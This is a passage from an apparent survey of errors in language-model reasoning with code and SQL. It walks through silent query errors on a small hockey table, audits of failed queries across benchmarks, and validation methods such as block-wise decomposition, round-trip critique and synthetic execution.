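They had a language model examine more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. In every combination of model and dataset they examined, at least 15% of errors came from the model overriding a correct result, as in the case above. When a trace ends with a single number, a program can detect this error by comparing that number with the answer, but the error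 is harder to detect when the model has to combine several results.

A model's answer can also go beyond what the result of its code supports. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on competition mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not enough. Access to code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. But some solutions used code in place of an argument. For example, they tried many values and reported the smallest as the minimum without showing that nothing smaller exists.

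Using code had a modest effect on the reasoning on average. Among problems with correct answers, solutions written with code left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without code. GPT-5, acting as judge, chose the solutions without code 52.4% of the time, although it favored the ones with code for two of the seven models. The researchers also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as high risk and found that 54.3% used results in place of an argument. The rate among all solutions is presumably lower.

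Counting rows is enough to answer a question like "how many home games are in the table?" A query may not be enough when the question goes beyond the table. Suppose a user asks whether Minnesota always draws more than 16,000 people at home. A query finds three home games, all above 16,000, and the model answers, "Yes, always." The answer depends on the query, but the table covers only ten days in February, so it can't show what always happens.

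### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model while it writes a query. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 33 million to 1 billion parameters, on artificial questions with simple queries. They then searched for circuits, small sets of components that can do a task without the rest of the model. In the smallest model, a circuit of 14 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) reached 85.4% accuracy on the most basic queries.

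They also used sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret because only a few are active at once. The two methods found circuits that only partly overlapped. In a further analysis, SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers than table names did, so the model seems to determine the form of a query before its tables. The circuit search worked less well on the larger models, and even similar prompts gave different results.

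Ning and colleagues studied SmBoP, an older text-to-SQL model, by replacing words in 200 questions to see which replacements affected the query. They compared the most influential words with those that two SQL experts had marked as important. The overlap was lower when the model's query was wrong, but it didn't differ by type of error. Hard questions might cause both the low overlap and the wrong query, so this doesn't show that relying on the wrong words caused the errors.

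Internal signals can still warn that a model's choice may be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the tables and columns for a query. Its stated probabilities were close to 1 whether it was right or wrong, but small classifiers that read its hidden states, the numbers passing between its layers, could separate wrong choices from right ones very well. With these classifiers, the system declined to choose tables for about 32% of BIRD questions and chose exactly the right ones for 98.9% of the rest, up from 79.7% when it had to answer every time. For 12.8% of all questions, it declined although its choice would have been right.

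*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the correct result of a calculation can be recovered from a model's hidden states even when the model writes a wrong one. The hidden states may therefore contain information about an error even when the model's trace does not.

These studies cover which keyword, table or digit a model writes, mostly in small models. They are far from explaining how a large model chooses its sub-questions. For example, they can't explain why a model would check only two of the three claims in a statement, or why it would write `LIKE 'Minnesota%'` for one user and an exact match for another.

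## Queries that run but answer a different question

An answer taken directly from a query's result can still be wrong, because the query may retrieve something other than what the user asked for. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) divides text-to-SQL failures into syntax errors and semantic errors. A query with a syntax error breaks one of the database's rules, and the database rejects it with a message. Semantic errors produce no error message, because the query runs but returns the wrong data. The result looks like any other, so somebody has to compare it with a known answer or notice that it makes no sense.

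### Removing the errors that databases report

In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 500 questions about a fictional supply business with eight tables in an Oracle database. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the other, it also received the table and column names, and a program checked the column names in its query before the query ran.

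| What the model received | Right result | Ran, wrong result | Database error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 11 | 1 | 488 |
| Question and names, with a check | 313 | 174 | 13 |

Without the names, the model had to guess them. In a sample of 50 rejected queries, 41 used a table or column that didn't exist. The check works well against such mistakes because the database holds a complete list of its columns. If a query contains `O.ORDERDATE` and the column is called `O_ORDERDATE`, the program corrects it. If no correction is obvious, the program sends the model a list of valid columns. The check saved 37 queries.

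Correct results rose from 11 to 313, but silent errors rose from 1 to 174. A user of the first version would have seen an error message almost every time. With the second version, more than a third of the queries that ran returned a wrong result without warning.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to repair the 174 silent errors by comparing each result with that of a reference query, telling GPT-4o-mini when its result was wrong, and letting it try again. This fixed none of them. A stronger model might have fixed some, but telling any model only that its result is wrong gives it less to work with than a list of valid columns, and in ordinary use there is no reference result to compare with.

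TAHOE shows a similar pattern with a much stronger model, GPT-5.5. It collects short hints from past errors and adds them to the prompt. On 434 questions not used to produce the hints, the share of valid queries rose from 90.2% to 99.1%, but the share with the right result rose only from 56.2% to 58.1%. The share of queries that were valid but wrong therefore rose from about 34% to 41%.

### Four silent errors in the hockey table

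A query on the small `games` table can look reasonable and still be wrong. The first error is the exact match on "Minnesota", which finds two home games instead of three.

The second error involves ties. Suppose a user asks which game drew the largest crowd:

```
SELECT date, visitor FROM games ORDER BY attendance DESC LIMIT 1
```

The query sorts the games from highest to lowest attendance and keeps one row. The games of 5 and 7 February both drew 18,000 people. In SQLite, a small database that many benchmarks use, `LIMIT 1` drops one of them, and the result doesn't show the tie. PostgreSQL places missing values first when it sorts in descending order, so there the same query returns the game of 9 February, which has no attendance figure.

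The third error comes from the missing attendance. `AVG(attendance)` returns 17,000, the average of four games. Dividing the total attendance by `COUNT(*)` returns 13,600, because this treats the missing attendance on 9 February as zero. Each number looks like an average over five games. A checker can find the missing value by comparing `COUNT(attendance)`, which skips missing values and returns 4, with `COUNT(*)`, which returns 5.

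The fourth error needs a second table, `broadcasts`, which lists the channels that showed each game:

| date | channel |
|---|---|
| 5 Feb | Local |
| 5 Feb | National |
| 7 Feb | Local |
| 11 Feb | Local |

A user asks how many of Minnesota's home games were on television, and the model writes:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games
JOIN broadcasts ON games.date = broadcasts.date
WHERE home LIKE 'Minnesota%'                          result: 4
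```

Minnesota played only three home games, but the join pairs the 5 February game with two channels, so the query counts it twice. The same join would give a total attendance of 71,000 for these games instead of 53,000. Using `SUM(DISTINCT attendance)` wouldn't fix the total, because it adds each different number once. Two of the games had crowds of 18,000, so it would count only one of them and return 35,000.

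A query can also be right when somebody checks it and go wrong later. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, built a benchmark of 550 questions and paired each question with a plausible wrong query that runs. One of their traps is the condition `NOT IN`. On the hockey table, it could serve to find visiting teams that never hosted a game:

```
SELECT DISTINCT visitor FROM games
WHERE visitor NOT IN (SELECT home FROM games)         result: Detroit, Chicago
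```

The query is correct today, but if somebody adds a sixth game and leaves the home team blank, it returns nothing. The database can't determine whether Detroit equals the missing team, so the condition is "unknown" for Detroit and the row drops out. The same happens to Chicago. The benchmark pairs such questions with a safer form, `NOT EXISTS`, which the blank doesn't affect.

### Where an error enters the trace

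Suppose a user asks what share of Minnesota's home games drew more than 17,000 people. Two of the three did, so the answer is 67%. A system might count the home games, count those that drew more than 17,000 people, and divide the second number by the first. The table shows an error at each of four points.

| Where the error enters | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | The first sub-question leaves out "home", so the system counts all five games | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
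| Column or value | Both queries look for exactly "Minnesota" | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
| Query | The second query combines its conditions wrongly and returns 3 | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
| Combination | Both counts are right, but the database drops the fraction | 2 ÷ 3 = 0% |

The faulty condition in the third row is easy to overlook:

```
WHERE home = 'Minnesota Wild' OR home = 'Minnesota' AND attendance > 17000
```

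SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the attendance condition covers only the rows spelled "Minnesota". The query therefore includes the game of 11 February, although it drew exactly 17,000 people. Parentheses around the two spelling conditions would fix this. The error in the last row occurs because SQLite and PostgreSQL discard the fraction when they divide one whole number by another.

A checker can find the first of these errors by comparing the sub-questions with the original question. Finding the second requires looking at the values in the table, and finding the third requires knowing some SQL. The second and third errors both give 100%, so a checker can't identify the faulty step from the wrong answer alone. An error can also lie in how two pieces fit together, even when each is right on its own.

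### When a wrong result becomes a premise

In a system that fills blanks in sentences with query results, a wrong count produces a sentence like "Minnesota played at home 2 times". Nothing in the sentence marks the number as less reliable than any other, so the model that receives it uses the wrong number in its reasoning.

Suppose the next step calculates the average home attendance by dividing a total by a count. The right result is 53,000 ÷ 3, or about 17,667. If only the count uses the exact match, the result is 53,000 ÷ 2 = 26,500. A careful reader should notice that no game in the table drew that many people. But if the total uses the exact match too, the result is 36,000 ÷ 2 = 18,000, which looks plausible and so hides the mistake.

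Errors can spread further when the later steps are more complicated. In *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first retrieves data with queries and saves the results as intermediate tables, then analyses them in Python. In one example, about a film rental business, the system has to divide each film's revenue equally among its actors, pick each actor's three highest-earning films, and average the actor's shares.

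The model retrieves two tables for this, one with the revenue of 958 films and one with 5,462 pairs of actors and films. It keeps them separate because a single join would repeat each payment once for every actor in the film, turning about 16,000 payments into about 96,000 rows, the same double counting as with the television channels. If the revenue table were wrong, the shares would be wrong and the Python program might pick the wrong three films, even if every line of the program were correct. Yang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their system.

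If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, nearly a quarter of the traces would contain at least one error. But real errors are not independent, partly because the same misunderstanding can affect several steps. A model that fails to recognize "Minnesota Wild" is likely to miss it in every query that uses the team's name. In the extreme case, if all five steps always went wrong together, the whole chain would be right 95% of the time.

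Another reason is that some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model answers five-step questions, getting every step right on 90% of them and each step right only half the time on the rest. The average step is still right 95% of the time, but the whole chain is now right about 90% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵). The Oracle study shows a similar difference in difficulty, though it measured whole queries rather than steps. SAL returned the right result for 96% of simple questions, 95% of medium ones and 41% of complex ones. The complex questions accounted for about 178 of its 187 failures.

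When errors in different steps share a cause, the whole chain is correct more than 77% of the time, but the errors are also harder to catch. Two steps that contain the same mistake are less likely to contradict each other.

### What audits of failed queries found

Several research teams have sorted failed queries by type of error. In *GRIPS*, Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined a system in which a model writes one query per question, without sub-questions. The system wrongly answered 484 of 1,958 questions about athletes' medals from the TempTabQA-C dataset and 153 of 276 questions from BIRD. The researchers gave each wrong answer one label, based on where the error first appeared.

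| First error | TempTabQA-C | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: the query uses the wrong column, value, filter, part of the table or join | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Operator: the query finds the right data but calculates, compares or ranks it wrongly | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| Execution: there is no usable query or answer | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Only about 14 failures in the first set and 5 in the second fell into the execution category. In one BIRD failure, the question was about high schools in Monterey, and the query searched for Monterey in the city column, while the reference query used the county column. In a TempTabQA-C failure, the system found the right part of an athlete's record but applied "before 2019" incorrectly and returned 0 medals instead of 4.

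Under the labelling rule, a query with both a wrong column and a wrong calculation counts only as a grounding error, because the column comes first. The percentages for operator errors are therefore minimums. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one main cause can be subjective. It's also unclear which model wrote the queries. The paper gives accuracy scores for the same system with two models, and either set of scores would mean more failures than the audit covers.

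In the Oracle study, the most common silent error was grouping or totalling the data wrongly, for example by month when the question asked about years. From looking at the outputs, Mishra and colleagues estimated that such errors made up 60–70% of the 174 silent errors, and that wrong joins and wrong filters made up 15–20% each. They classed all 174 as reasoning errors unrelated to knowledge of the schema because the queries ran. But a query can run with a wrong value in it. Their database stores regions under names such as "Region#2", so a query for "ASIA" would return nothing and also be classed as a reasoning error.

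The two studies differ partly because BIRD's databases are messier. The Oracle study used eight clearly organised tables and gave the model their column names, so the model had fewer chances to pick a wrong column.

The audit of ProSPy, a system with separate stages, used the Spider 2.0 benchmark. With the model DeepSeek V3.2, the largest source of failure was data retrieval, which failed on 27.6% of all questions, or roughly 47% of the questions the system got wrong. With Claude 4.5 Opus, it was the Python analysis, which failed on 21.4% of all questions, or roughly 54% of those the system got wrong.

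It makes sense that a better model's failures shift toward the analysis stage, because it retrieves the right data more often and so has more chances to fail there. But Yang and colleagues don't explain how they assigned failures to stages, and a wrong intermediate table that ruins the analysis could count as a failure of either retrieval or analysis. Their category for Python errors also includes programs that crash, so not all of these failures were silent.

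*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the failures of six models on BIRD. In 41.3% of cases, the model had misunderstood the database, for instance by assuming the wrong format for a value. In 24.8%, it had misunderstood the question, and in 33.9%, it had understood both but written the wrong SQL. GPT-4o's labels were right in 88 of the 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, so differences of a few points mean little. The first two categories add up to 66.1%, close to the 64.7% share of grounding errors that Mitra and colleagues found on BIRD. The categories don't match exactly, but both audits suggest that most failures on BIRD begin before any calculation.

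### Looking at the data before writing the query

If the model's main problem is that it doesn't know what the cells contain, it can look. In PV-SQL, the system by Tian and Zhang, the model may run up to five small queries, called probes, before it writes the real one. In their worked example, the question is about orders from California that were shipped late. The first probe asks for a few values from the state column:

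```
SELECT DISTINCT state FROM customers LIMIT 5          result: CA, NY, TX, ...
```

The model can now write `'CA'` instead of `'California'`, which would have returned no rows. On the hockey table, the same kind of probe on the `home` column would return Columbus, Minnesota, Dallas and Minnesota Wild, revealing the second spelling. In a table with hundreds of team names, a sample of five would probably miss it. To find it, the model would have to consider that there might be more than one spelling and search for names that contain "Minnesota".

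The probes gave PV-SQL useful but modest gains. Using GPT-4o, it scored 65.1% on BIRD with the probes and 62.1% without them. Removing them also lowered its score by 3.2 points on a smaller selection of BIRD questions and by 3.9 points on Spider.

Compared with GPT-4o alone, PV-SQL had 42% fewer errors from misunderstanding the database, 19% fewer from wrong SQL, and only 6% fewer from misunderstanding the question. These figures are for the whole system, so the probes may not account for all of the 42% drop. The small effect on misunderstood questions is expected, because looking at the data doesn't show what the user meant.

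The other part of PV-SQL is a checklist of fixed rules that match certain words in the question to SQL the query must contain. For example, "how many" requires `COUNT`, "average" requires `AVG`, and "largest" requires `MAX` or `LIMIT 1`. If the required SQL is missing, the model revises the query. The score on BIRD was 61.8% without these repairs and 59.1% when a model did the checking instead of the rules.

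The checklist catches omissions, such as a query for "the top 3" that returns every row. It would not catch any of the four errors in the hockey table. The query with the exact match and the one that counts a televised game twice both contain the required `COUNT`, the query for the average contains `AVG`, and the rule for "largest" accepts the `LIMIT 1` that drops a tied game.

Mitra and colleagues tried a different remedy, using a program with fixed rules to list the columns and values that match words in the question. The model receives this list before it writes the query. With everything else held constant, a short version of the list raised accuracy on the medal questions by 3.9 points for GPT-5-nano and 2.8 points for Llama-3.3-70B. A longer version with more technical detail did worse, and the effects on BIRD were smaller and mixed.

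Such a list is easy to check, but it can be incomplete. One printed example is for a question about the average number of test takers from schools in Fresno that opened in 1980. The list contains the test takers, the schools and the dates, but not Fresno. The model still gets the full question, so it can add the condition itself, but somebody who checked only the list would have to notice that the city was missing.

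### Questions with more than one reading

Some queries are marked wrong even though they follow a reasonable reading of the question. Monterey is both a city and a county in California, and the question about its high schools could have meant either. The audit labelled the query for the city an error because the reference query used the county, but another benchmark author could have chosen the city.

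Ties cause the same problem. TAHOE's main example of a silent error is a query for the "top product" that uses `LIMIT 1` when the user wanted all products that tied for first place. One question in *GRIPS* asks for the user who acquired the first "Autobiographer" badge on a website. A query that returned everyone who tied for first counted as wrong, while one that used `LIMIT 1` to return a single name counted as right. Both judgments may match what the people who wrote the questions meant, but no general rule about ties would give the expected answer to both questions.

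The PV-SQL example is about which product categories have the highest percentage of orders "shipped late in 2023", a phrase with at least three readings. The model's probes returned shipping dates and required dates, and it concluded that an order was late if it shipped after the required date. It then kept only orders placed in 2023. The final query therefore leaves out an order placed in December 2022 and shipped late in January 2023, although that order was also "shipped late in 2023". The phrase could also mean that the order shipped towards the end of the year.

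The trace shows how the model defined "late" and which date the query uses, neither of which a reader could learn from the answer alone. But it presents the definition as something the model learned from the data, without mentioning that there was a choice. The data allowed that definition but didn't require it. A reader who meant something else by "late" has to compare the SQL with their own definition to find the mismatch.

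TAHOE tries to handle this by storing competing readings. One of its examples is a request for the base-10 logarithm of some counts. Zero has no logarithm, so a query can add 1 to every count first or treat the zeros as missing. For the counts 0 and 99, the first method gives logarithms of 0 and 2, with an average of 1. The second uses only the logarithm of 99, so the average is about 2. Both methods are in use, and neither causes an error.

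The system stores both under the same phrase, with a record of how often each one led to a right or wrong result, and gives the model this record when the phrase comes up again. Adding the records raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 69.0% to 79.4% on the same 113 questions that had produced the hints and the records. On the other 434 questions, the complete system gained only 1.9 points.

The records also depend on whose answers counted as right. In this test, the right answers came from reference queries, so the system learned the habits of the people who wrote the benchmark. A user who always treats zeros as missing would get a query that doesn't, and the recorded statistics would favour that query. Chen and colleagues designed a category of hints for individual users to deal with this, but could not test it because the benchmark has no information about users.

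Having a question answered more than once can reveal that it has several readings. For *ESQ-Bench*, a second person wrote a query for each question without seeing the first person's query, working from the question and a description of the intended result. When the two disagreed, the team revised the question or moved it to a category for ambiguous ones. A system could similarly write several queries and report differences in their results, for example that two games tied for the largest crowd. This would miss any reading the model never considers, and queries from the same model are likely to share a reading.

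## Checking a long query piece by piece

Most of the queries so far fit on a few lines, but queries in large organisations are often longer. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from the query logs of three private data warehouses. Its reference queries average 317 tokens, compared with 37 in BIRD, and one is more than 100 lines long.

When a model writes a query like that, a validator, which can be a person or a model, has to judge whether it answers the question. The validator usually has no reference query to compare it with, because the correct query is what the user asked the model to write. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) includes a query that a model wrote for a BEAVER question, with 13 named intermediate queries and 20 `SELECT`s. It runs and returns plausible rows, but it doesn't answer the question, and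 few people would be able to notice this by reading it from top to bottom.

DecoVal splits a finished query into smaller queries, called blocks, and a validator checks each block against its own sub-question. DecoVal can do this even if the model that wrote the query never split the question.

### Blocks that add up to the original query

A block can read tables from the database, the results of other blocks, or both, and the last block returns the answer. Putting each block's SQL back in place of its name turns the blocks into one long query again. The decomposition is valid if this recomposed query always returns the same result as the original. With q for the original query and D for the set of blocks,

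Compose(D) ≡ q,

where ≡ means that the results match on every database that obeys the schema's rules (for example, that no two parts share a number). They have to match down to repeated rows, and in their order if the query specifies one.

A valid decomposition preserves any errors in the original query. If that query wrongly counts two home games for Minnesota instead of three, the blocks must combine into a query that also counts two. Otherwise the validator would be checking a different query from the one the user runs.

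Zhang and colleagues don't let a language model split the query, because a model that rewrites a faulty query in pieces might silently correct the fault. The validator would then approve every piece, and the user would run the faulty original.

DecoVal splits the query with a program that follows fixed rules. The program may reorder ordinary joins and apply a condition earlier or later. Neither change affects the result, provided the conditions always give the same answer for the same row and can't cause an error. The program then cuts the query into blocks, copying conditions and calculations from the original text, and checks that putting the blocks back together gives the original. It rejects queries with constructs it can't represent.

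For each block, the validator receives the SQL, a requirement for what the block should return, a description of its inputs, and any known facts about them. The validator assumes the inputs match their description and checks only whether the SQL meets the requirement. The whole query passes if every block passes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every block meets its requirement, the whole query answers the question. The proof needs a valid decomposition, and it makes three assumptions about what the validator sees:

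- Each block's output is described to later blocks in a way that matches that block's own requirement.
- The listed facts follow from the schema's rules and the requirements of earlier blocks.
- The last block's requirement is the user's original question.

Under these assumptions, a wrong query always contains at least one faulty block, and a validator who never makes a mistake will find it.

The program handles the splitting and the facts, but a language model writes the requirements and descriptions. If the model could see a block's SQL while writing the requirement for that block, it might describe an error in the SQL as intended. So DecoVal withholds that SQL and gives the model the question, the block's output columns, and the blocks that use its output. The model can still write a wrong requirement, and then the proof no longer applies.

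A faulty block also doesn't prove that the whole query is wrong. A later block may, for instance, discard the rows that the faulty one got wrong.

### TPC-H Q17 in four blocks

TPC, an industry group that sets benchmarks for database systems, publishes a collection of business queries called TPC-H. Query 17, or Q17, calculates how much revenue a company would lose per year if it stopped accepting small orders for certain parts. An order counts as small if its quantity is less than 20% of the average quantity for the same part. The table `part` lists the parts, and each row of `lineitem` records the quantity and price of one part on one order. With shorter column names, the query is:

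```
SELECT SUM(item.price) / 7.0
FROM part
JOIN lineitem AS item ON item.part_id = part.id
WHERE part.brand = 'Brand#23' AND part.container = 'MED BOX'
  AND item.quantity < (SELECT 0.2 * AVG(other.quantity)
                       FROM lineitem AS other
                       WHERE other.part_id = part.id)
```

The query divides by 7 because the database covers seven years. The parentheses contain a correlated subquery, meaning it depends on the row the outer query is processing. For each order row, it calculates the threshold for that row's part.

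DecoVal splits the query into four blocks. In simplified SQL, they are:

```
B1      Which parts are eligible?
        SELECT id FROM part
        WHERE brand = 'Brand#23' AND container = 'MED BOX'

B2(x)   What is the threshold for part x?
        SELECT 0.2 * AVG(quantity) FROM lineitem
        WHERE part_id = x

B3      Which order rows for eligible parts are below their part's threshold?
        SELECT price FROM lineitem
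        JOIN B1 ON part_id = B1.id
        WHERE quantity < B2(B1.id)

B4      What is their total revenue per year?
        SELECT SUM(price) / 7.0 FROM B3
```

B2 works like a function. B3 gives it a part number, and it returns the threshold for that part.

If the model left out the last line of the original query's subquery, `WHERE other.part_id = part.id`, the database would compare every order with 20% of the average quantity ordered across all parts. Suppose customers order 10 of one part on average and 40 of another. The thresholds should be 2 and 8, but if both parts have the same number of orders, the faulty query would use 5 for both. It would wrongly count an order for 4 of the first part and miss an order for 6 of the second.

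This omission is easy to overlook in the whole query, because a line higher up also links the two part numbers and the subquery still looks like a sensible threshold. It is easier to see in B2, where the requirement is the threshold of part x but x is missing from the SQL.

The known facts also help catch joins that count a row twice. For B3, DecoVal uses the rule that part numbers are unique in `part` to derive that each one occurs only once in B1, so the join can't count an order twice. It could not derive such a fact for the hockey table's broadcasts, where one date can have two channels and the join counted a game twice. A missing fact only hints at an error, though, because DecoVal's rules don't find every fact that holds.

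### Choosing the size of the blocks

Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but there are more of them. DecoVal scores the possible ways of cutting a query and searches for the one with the highest score. For a block b and a decomposition D with n different blocks, the formulas, with slightly simplified symbols, are:

```
excess(x, b)  =  max(0, v(x, b) − θ(x)) / max(θ(x), 1)
F(b)          =  s(b)^γ × exp( −β × Σ excess(x, b) )
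U(D)          =  exp( −μ × n ) × F(b₁) × F(b₂) × … × F(bₙ)
```

- x is a feature that makes SQL harder to check, such as the number of joins, conditions or negations, and Σ adds up the excess over all features.
- v(x, b) is how much of that feature the block contains.
- θ(x) is how much of it the validator can handle comfortably. The defaults include two joins, three conditions and a length of 150 tokens.
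- s(b) is a score of up to 1 for whether the block's output means something by itself and relates to the question. A language model supplies the ratings behind it.
- γ sets how much that score counts (0.25 by default).
- β sets how quickly reliability falls when a block exceeds the limits (ln 2, or about 0.69).
- μ is the price of one more judgement (0.001).
- F(b) is the estimated chance that the validator judges the block correctly.
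- U(D) is the score for the whole decomposition.

A block with six conditions is over the limit of three, so its excess is (6 − 3) / 3 = 1. If everything else is within limits and s(b) is 1, F(b) is exp(−ln 2) = 0.5. Cutting the block into two blocks of three conditions each removes the excess. The new block might have a meaning score of 0.95, which gives it an F of about 0.99. The score U then rises from about 0.50 to 0.985, so the cut is worthwhile. Once every block is within the limits, further cuts only lower the score.

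The meaning score discourages cuts that are allowed but hard to understand. In Q17, for example, "parts of this brand in this container" is a natural unit, but a block that applies the same two conditions after joining parts to orders is harder to name.

Zhang and colleagues set the limits by hand, based on research into where people and models make mistakes with SQL and on their own judgement. They did not fit the limits to any validator's record. Multiplying the F values assumes that mistakes on different blocks are independent, which may not hold if a validator misunderstands the question.

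### Twenty people and 34 judgements

Zhang and colleagues invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 took part. Without help from a language model, each participant judged two model-written queries, one as a whole and one in blocks. The queries answered two BEAVER questions about university departments and course enrolment.

Twenty people made two judgements each, but the results include only 34 of those 40, 17 for whole queries and 17 for blocks. The researchers had prepared two correct and two wrong queries for each question, but dropped one correct query per question because too few people had judged it. The six missing judgements were presumably of the two dropped queries.

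| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time, wrong queries | 486 seconds | 931 seconds |
| Median time, correct queries | 947 seconds | 708 seconds |

If blocks made no difference, a gap as large as 10 against 4 would occur by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Blocks probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the 11 judgements in each column cover only four wrong queries. The six correct judgements are even weaker evidence about false alarms, because a validator who wrongly rejected 30% of correct queries would still have about a 12% chance of accepting all six.

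The four errors were all silent ones:

- A subquery looked for a department's highest enrolment over all terms instead of the one in the question.
- `LIMIT 1` kept only one of several tied courses.
- The query tested for average enrolment before high enrolment, in a way that meant no course could ever count as high.
- A division of whole numbers dropped the fraction from an average.

When people checked queries in blocks, nine of their ten rejections were of the faulty block or one that used its result. Rejecting a whole query doesn't show where the error is in the same way, but people could often explain what was wrong. Across both formats, the explanation named the actual error in 12 of the 14 rejections of wrong queries.

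People spent nearly twice as long on wrong queries when they checked them in blocks as when they checked them whole. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who finds an error in a whole query can stop at once, while people with blocks had to judge every block. But only four of the 11 people with whole queries found the error. The other seven accepted the query, so stopping early doesn't explain their shorter times. Blocks may have helped partly by making people look longer, and the study had no group that spent the same time on a whole query.

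DecoVal's requirements may also have mattered, because they state what the SQL should do and so give the reader something to compare it with. In earlier studies of step-by-step explanations, the sentence beside each step described what the SQL did.

The researchers made the task easier than ordinary work in one respect, by giving the columns clear names and rewording the questions so that each had only one reading. The study so hardly tested for misreadings of the data or the question, which caused about two-thirds of failures in audits of BIRD.

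### Language models as validators

Language models can judge far more queries than 20 students can. Zhang and colleagues took 270 questions from BEAVER and 35 from Spider 2.0. DIN-SQL, using GPT-6 Luna, wrote one query for each question. By the benchmarks' own tests, 62 of the 305 queries were correct and 243 were wrong.

Some of these labels are doubtful. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found errors in 62.8% of a related version of Spider 2.0, and *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that some BEAVER questions allow several reasonable queries.

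The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the validator. Recall is the share of wrong queries it rejected, and specificity is the share of correct queries it accepted. In the second row, the model judged the whole query as many times as there were blocks, and one rejection was enough to reject the query.

| What the model judged | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query, once | 25.1% (61 queries) | 88.7% (55 queries) |
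| Whole query, repeatedly | 34.2% (83) | 88.7% (55) |
| Blocks | 39.9% (97) | 85.5% (53) |

Checking queries block by block caught 36 more wrong queries than checking each whole query once. But checking the whole query repeatedly caught 22 more than checking it once, so over half of the gain from blocks could have come from judging more often. The remaining 14 are better evidence that splitting the query helps. Checking by block helped more with complicated queries, raising recall by 17 to 20 points in the more complex half of the set and by 10 to 13 points in the simpler half.

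With blocks, the model still missed 60% of the wrong queries. Nearly three-quarters of the queries it accepted were wrong, partly because there were few correct ones to accept. A validator that rejected every query would have been right 79.7% of the time, more often than any method in the study, so recall and specificity are more useful here than overall accuracy.

The share of wrong queries in a test also affects how many rejections are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report that over 90% of DecoVal's rejections were justified, but four out of five queries in the test were wrong. If only 20 out of 100 were wrong, and the model's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would reject about 8 wrong queries and 10 correct ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms.

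Checking a query in blocks cost about $0.08, compared with $0.02 for checking it all at once. The block-by-block check took nine model calls, including those that wrote the requirements and descriptions.

### Translating back and running on invented data

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested two other checks that go beyond reading the SQL and that a validator can run without a reference query.

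In round-trip critique, a model translates the query back into a question without seeing the original. The model then rates the similarity of the two questions from 1 to 5, and the query passes with a score of at least 4. If a query for Minnesota's home games used the `visitor` column by mistake, the model would translate it as "How many away games did Minnesota play?", and the mismatch would be obvious. But the model would translate the query with `home = 'Minnesota'` as "How many home games did Minnesota play?", and the query would pass even though it misses the game listed under "Minnesota Wild".

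In synthetic execution, a model invents a tiny database and works out what the answer to the question should be on it. A real database system then runs the query on the same data, and the query passes if its result matches the model's answer. To test a query for the game with the largest crowd, the model might invent two games that tie. A query with `LIMIT 1` would return only one of them and fail. The check would catch the spelling problem only if the model invented a team whose name is spelled two ways.

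The model can invent the answer first and then data to match it, or the data first and then the answer. Inventing the answer first caught slightly more errors, and the figures below use that order. Alrashed and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for all the checks, on queries for the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks.

| Check | Wrong queries rejected | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the SQL | 22.5% | 6.2% |
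| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Round-trip and synthetic execution | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

In the last two rows, a query had to pass every check. The errors of round-trip critique and synthetic execution were almost unrelated. Together, the two checks rejected 30.5% of correct queries, compared with the 30.0% expected if their errors were independent. Using both helps catch wrong queries, because one that passes one check may well fail the other, but it also rejects more correct queries than either check alone.

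Some of those rejections were justified because the benchmark's own query was wrong. After examining a sample, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution rejected only about 4.2% of truly correct queries. In other cases, the test was wrong. For a question about the average height of some superheroes, the model invented a database that used −1 for missing heights, which distorted the average.

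A system can use such checks to decide when not to answer. Alrashed and colleagues started with a system that was right 73.0% of the time. When it answered only if all three checks passed, it answered 59.2% of questions and was right 83.1% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, this would prevent about 170 wrong answers and withhold about 238 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The two new checks together take over 90 seconds per query, compared with about eight for reading the SQL.

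Zhang and colleagues applied both checks to their 305 longer queries with GPT-5.6 Sol, first to whole queries and then to each block:

| Check | Wrong queries rejected (of 243) | Correct queries rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip, whole query | 43 | 3 |
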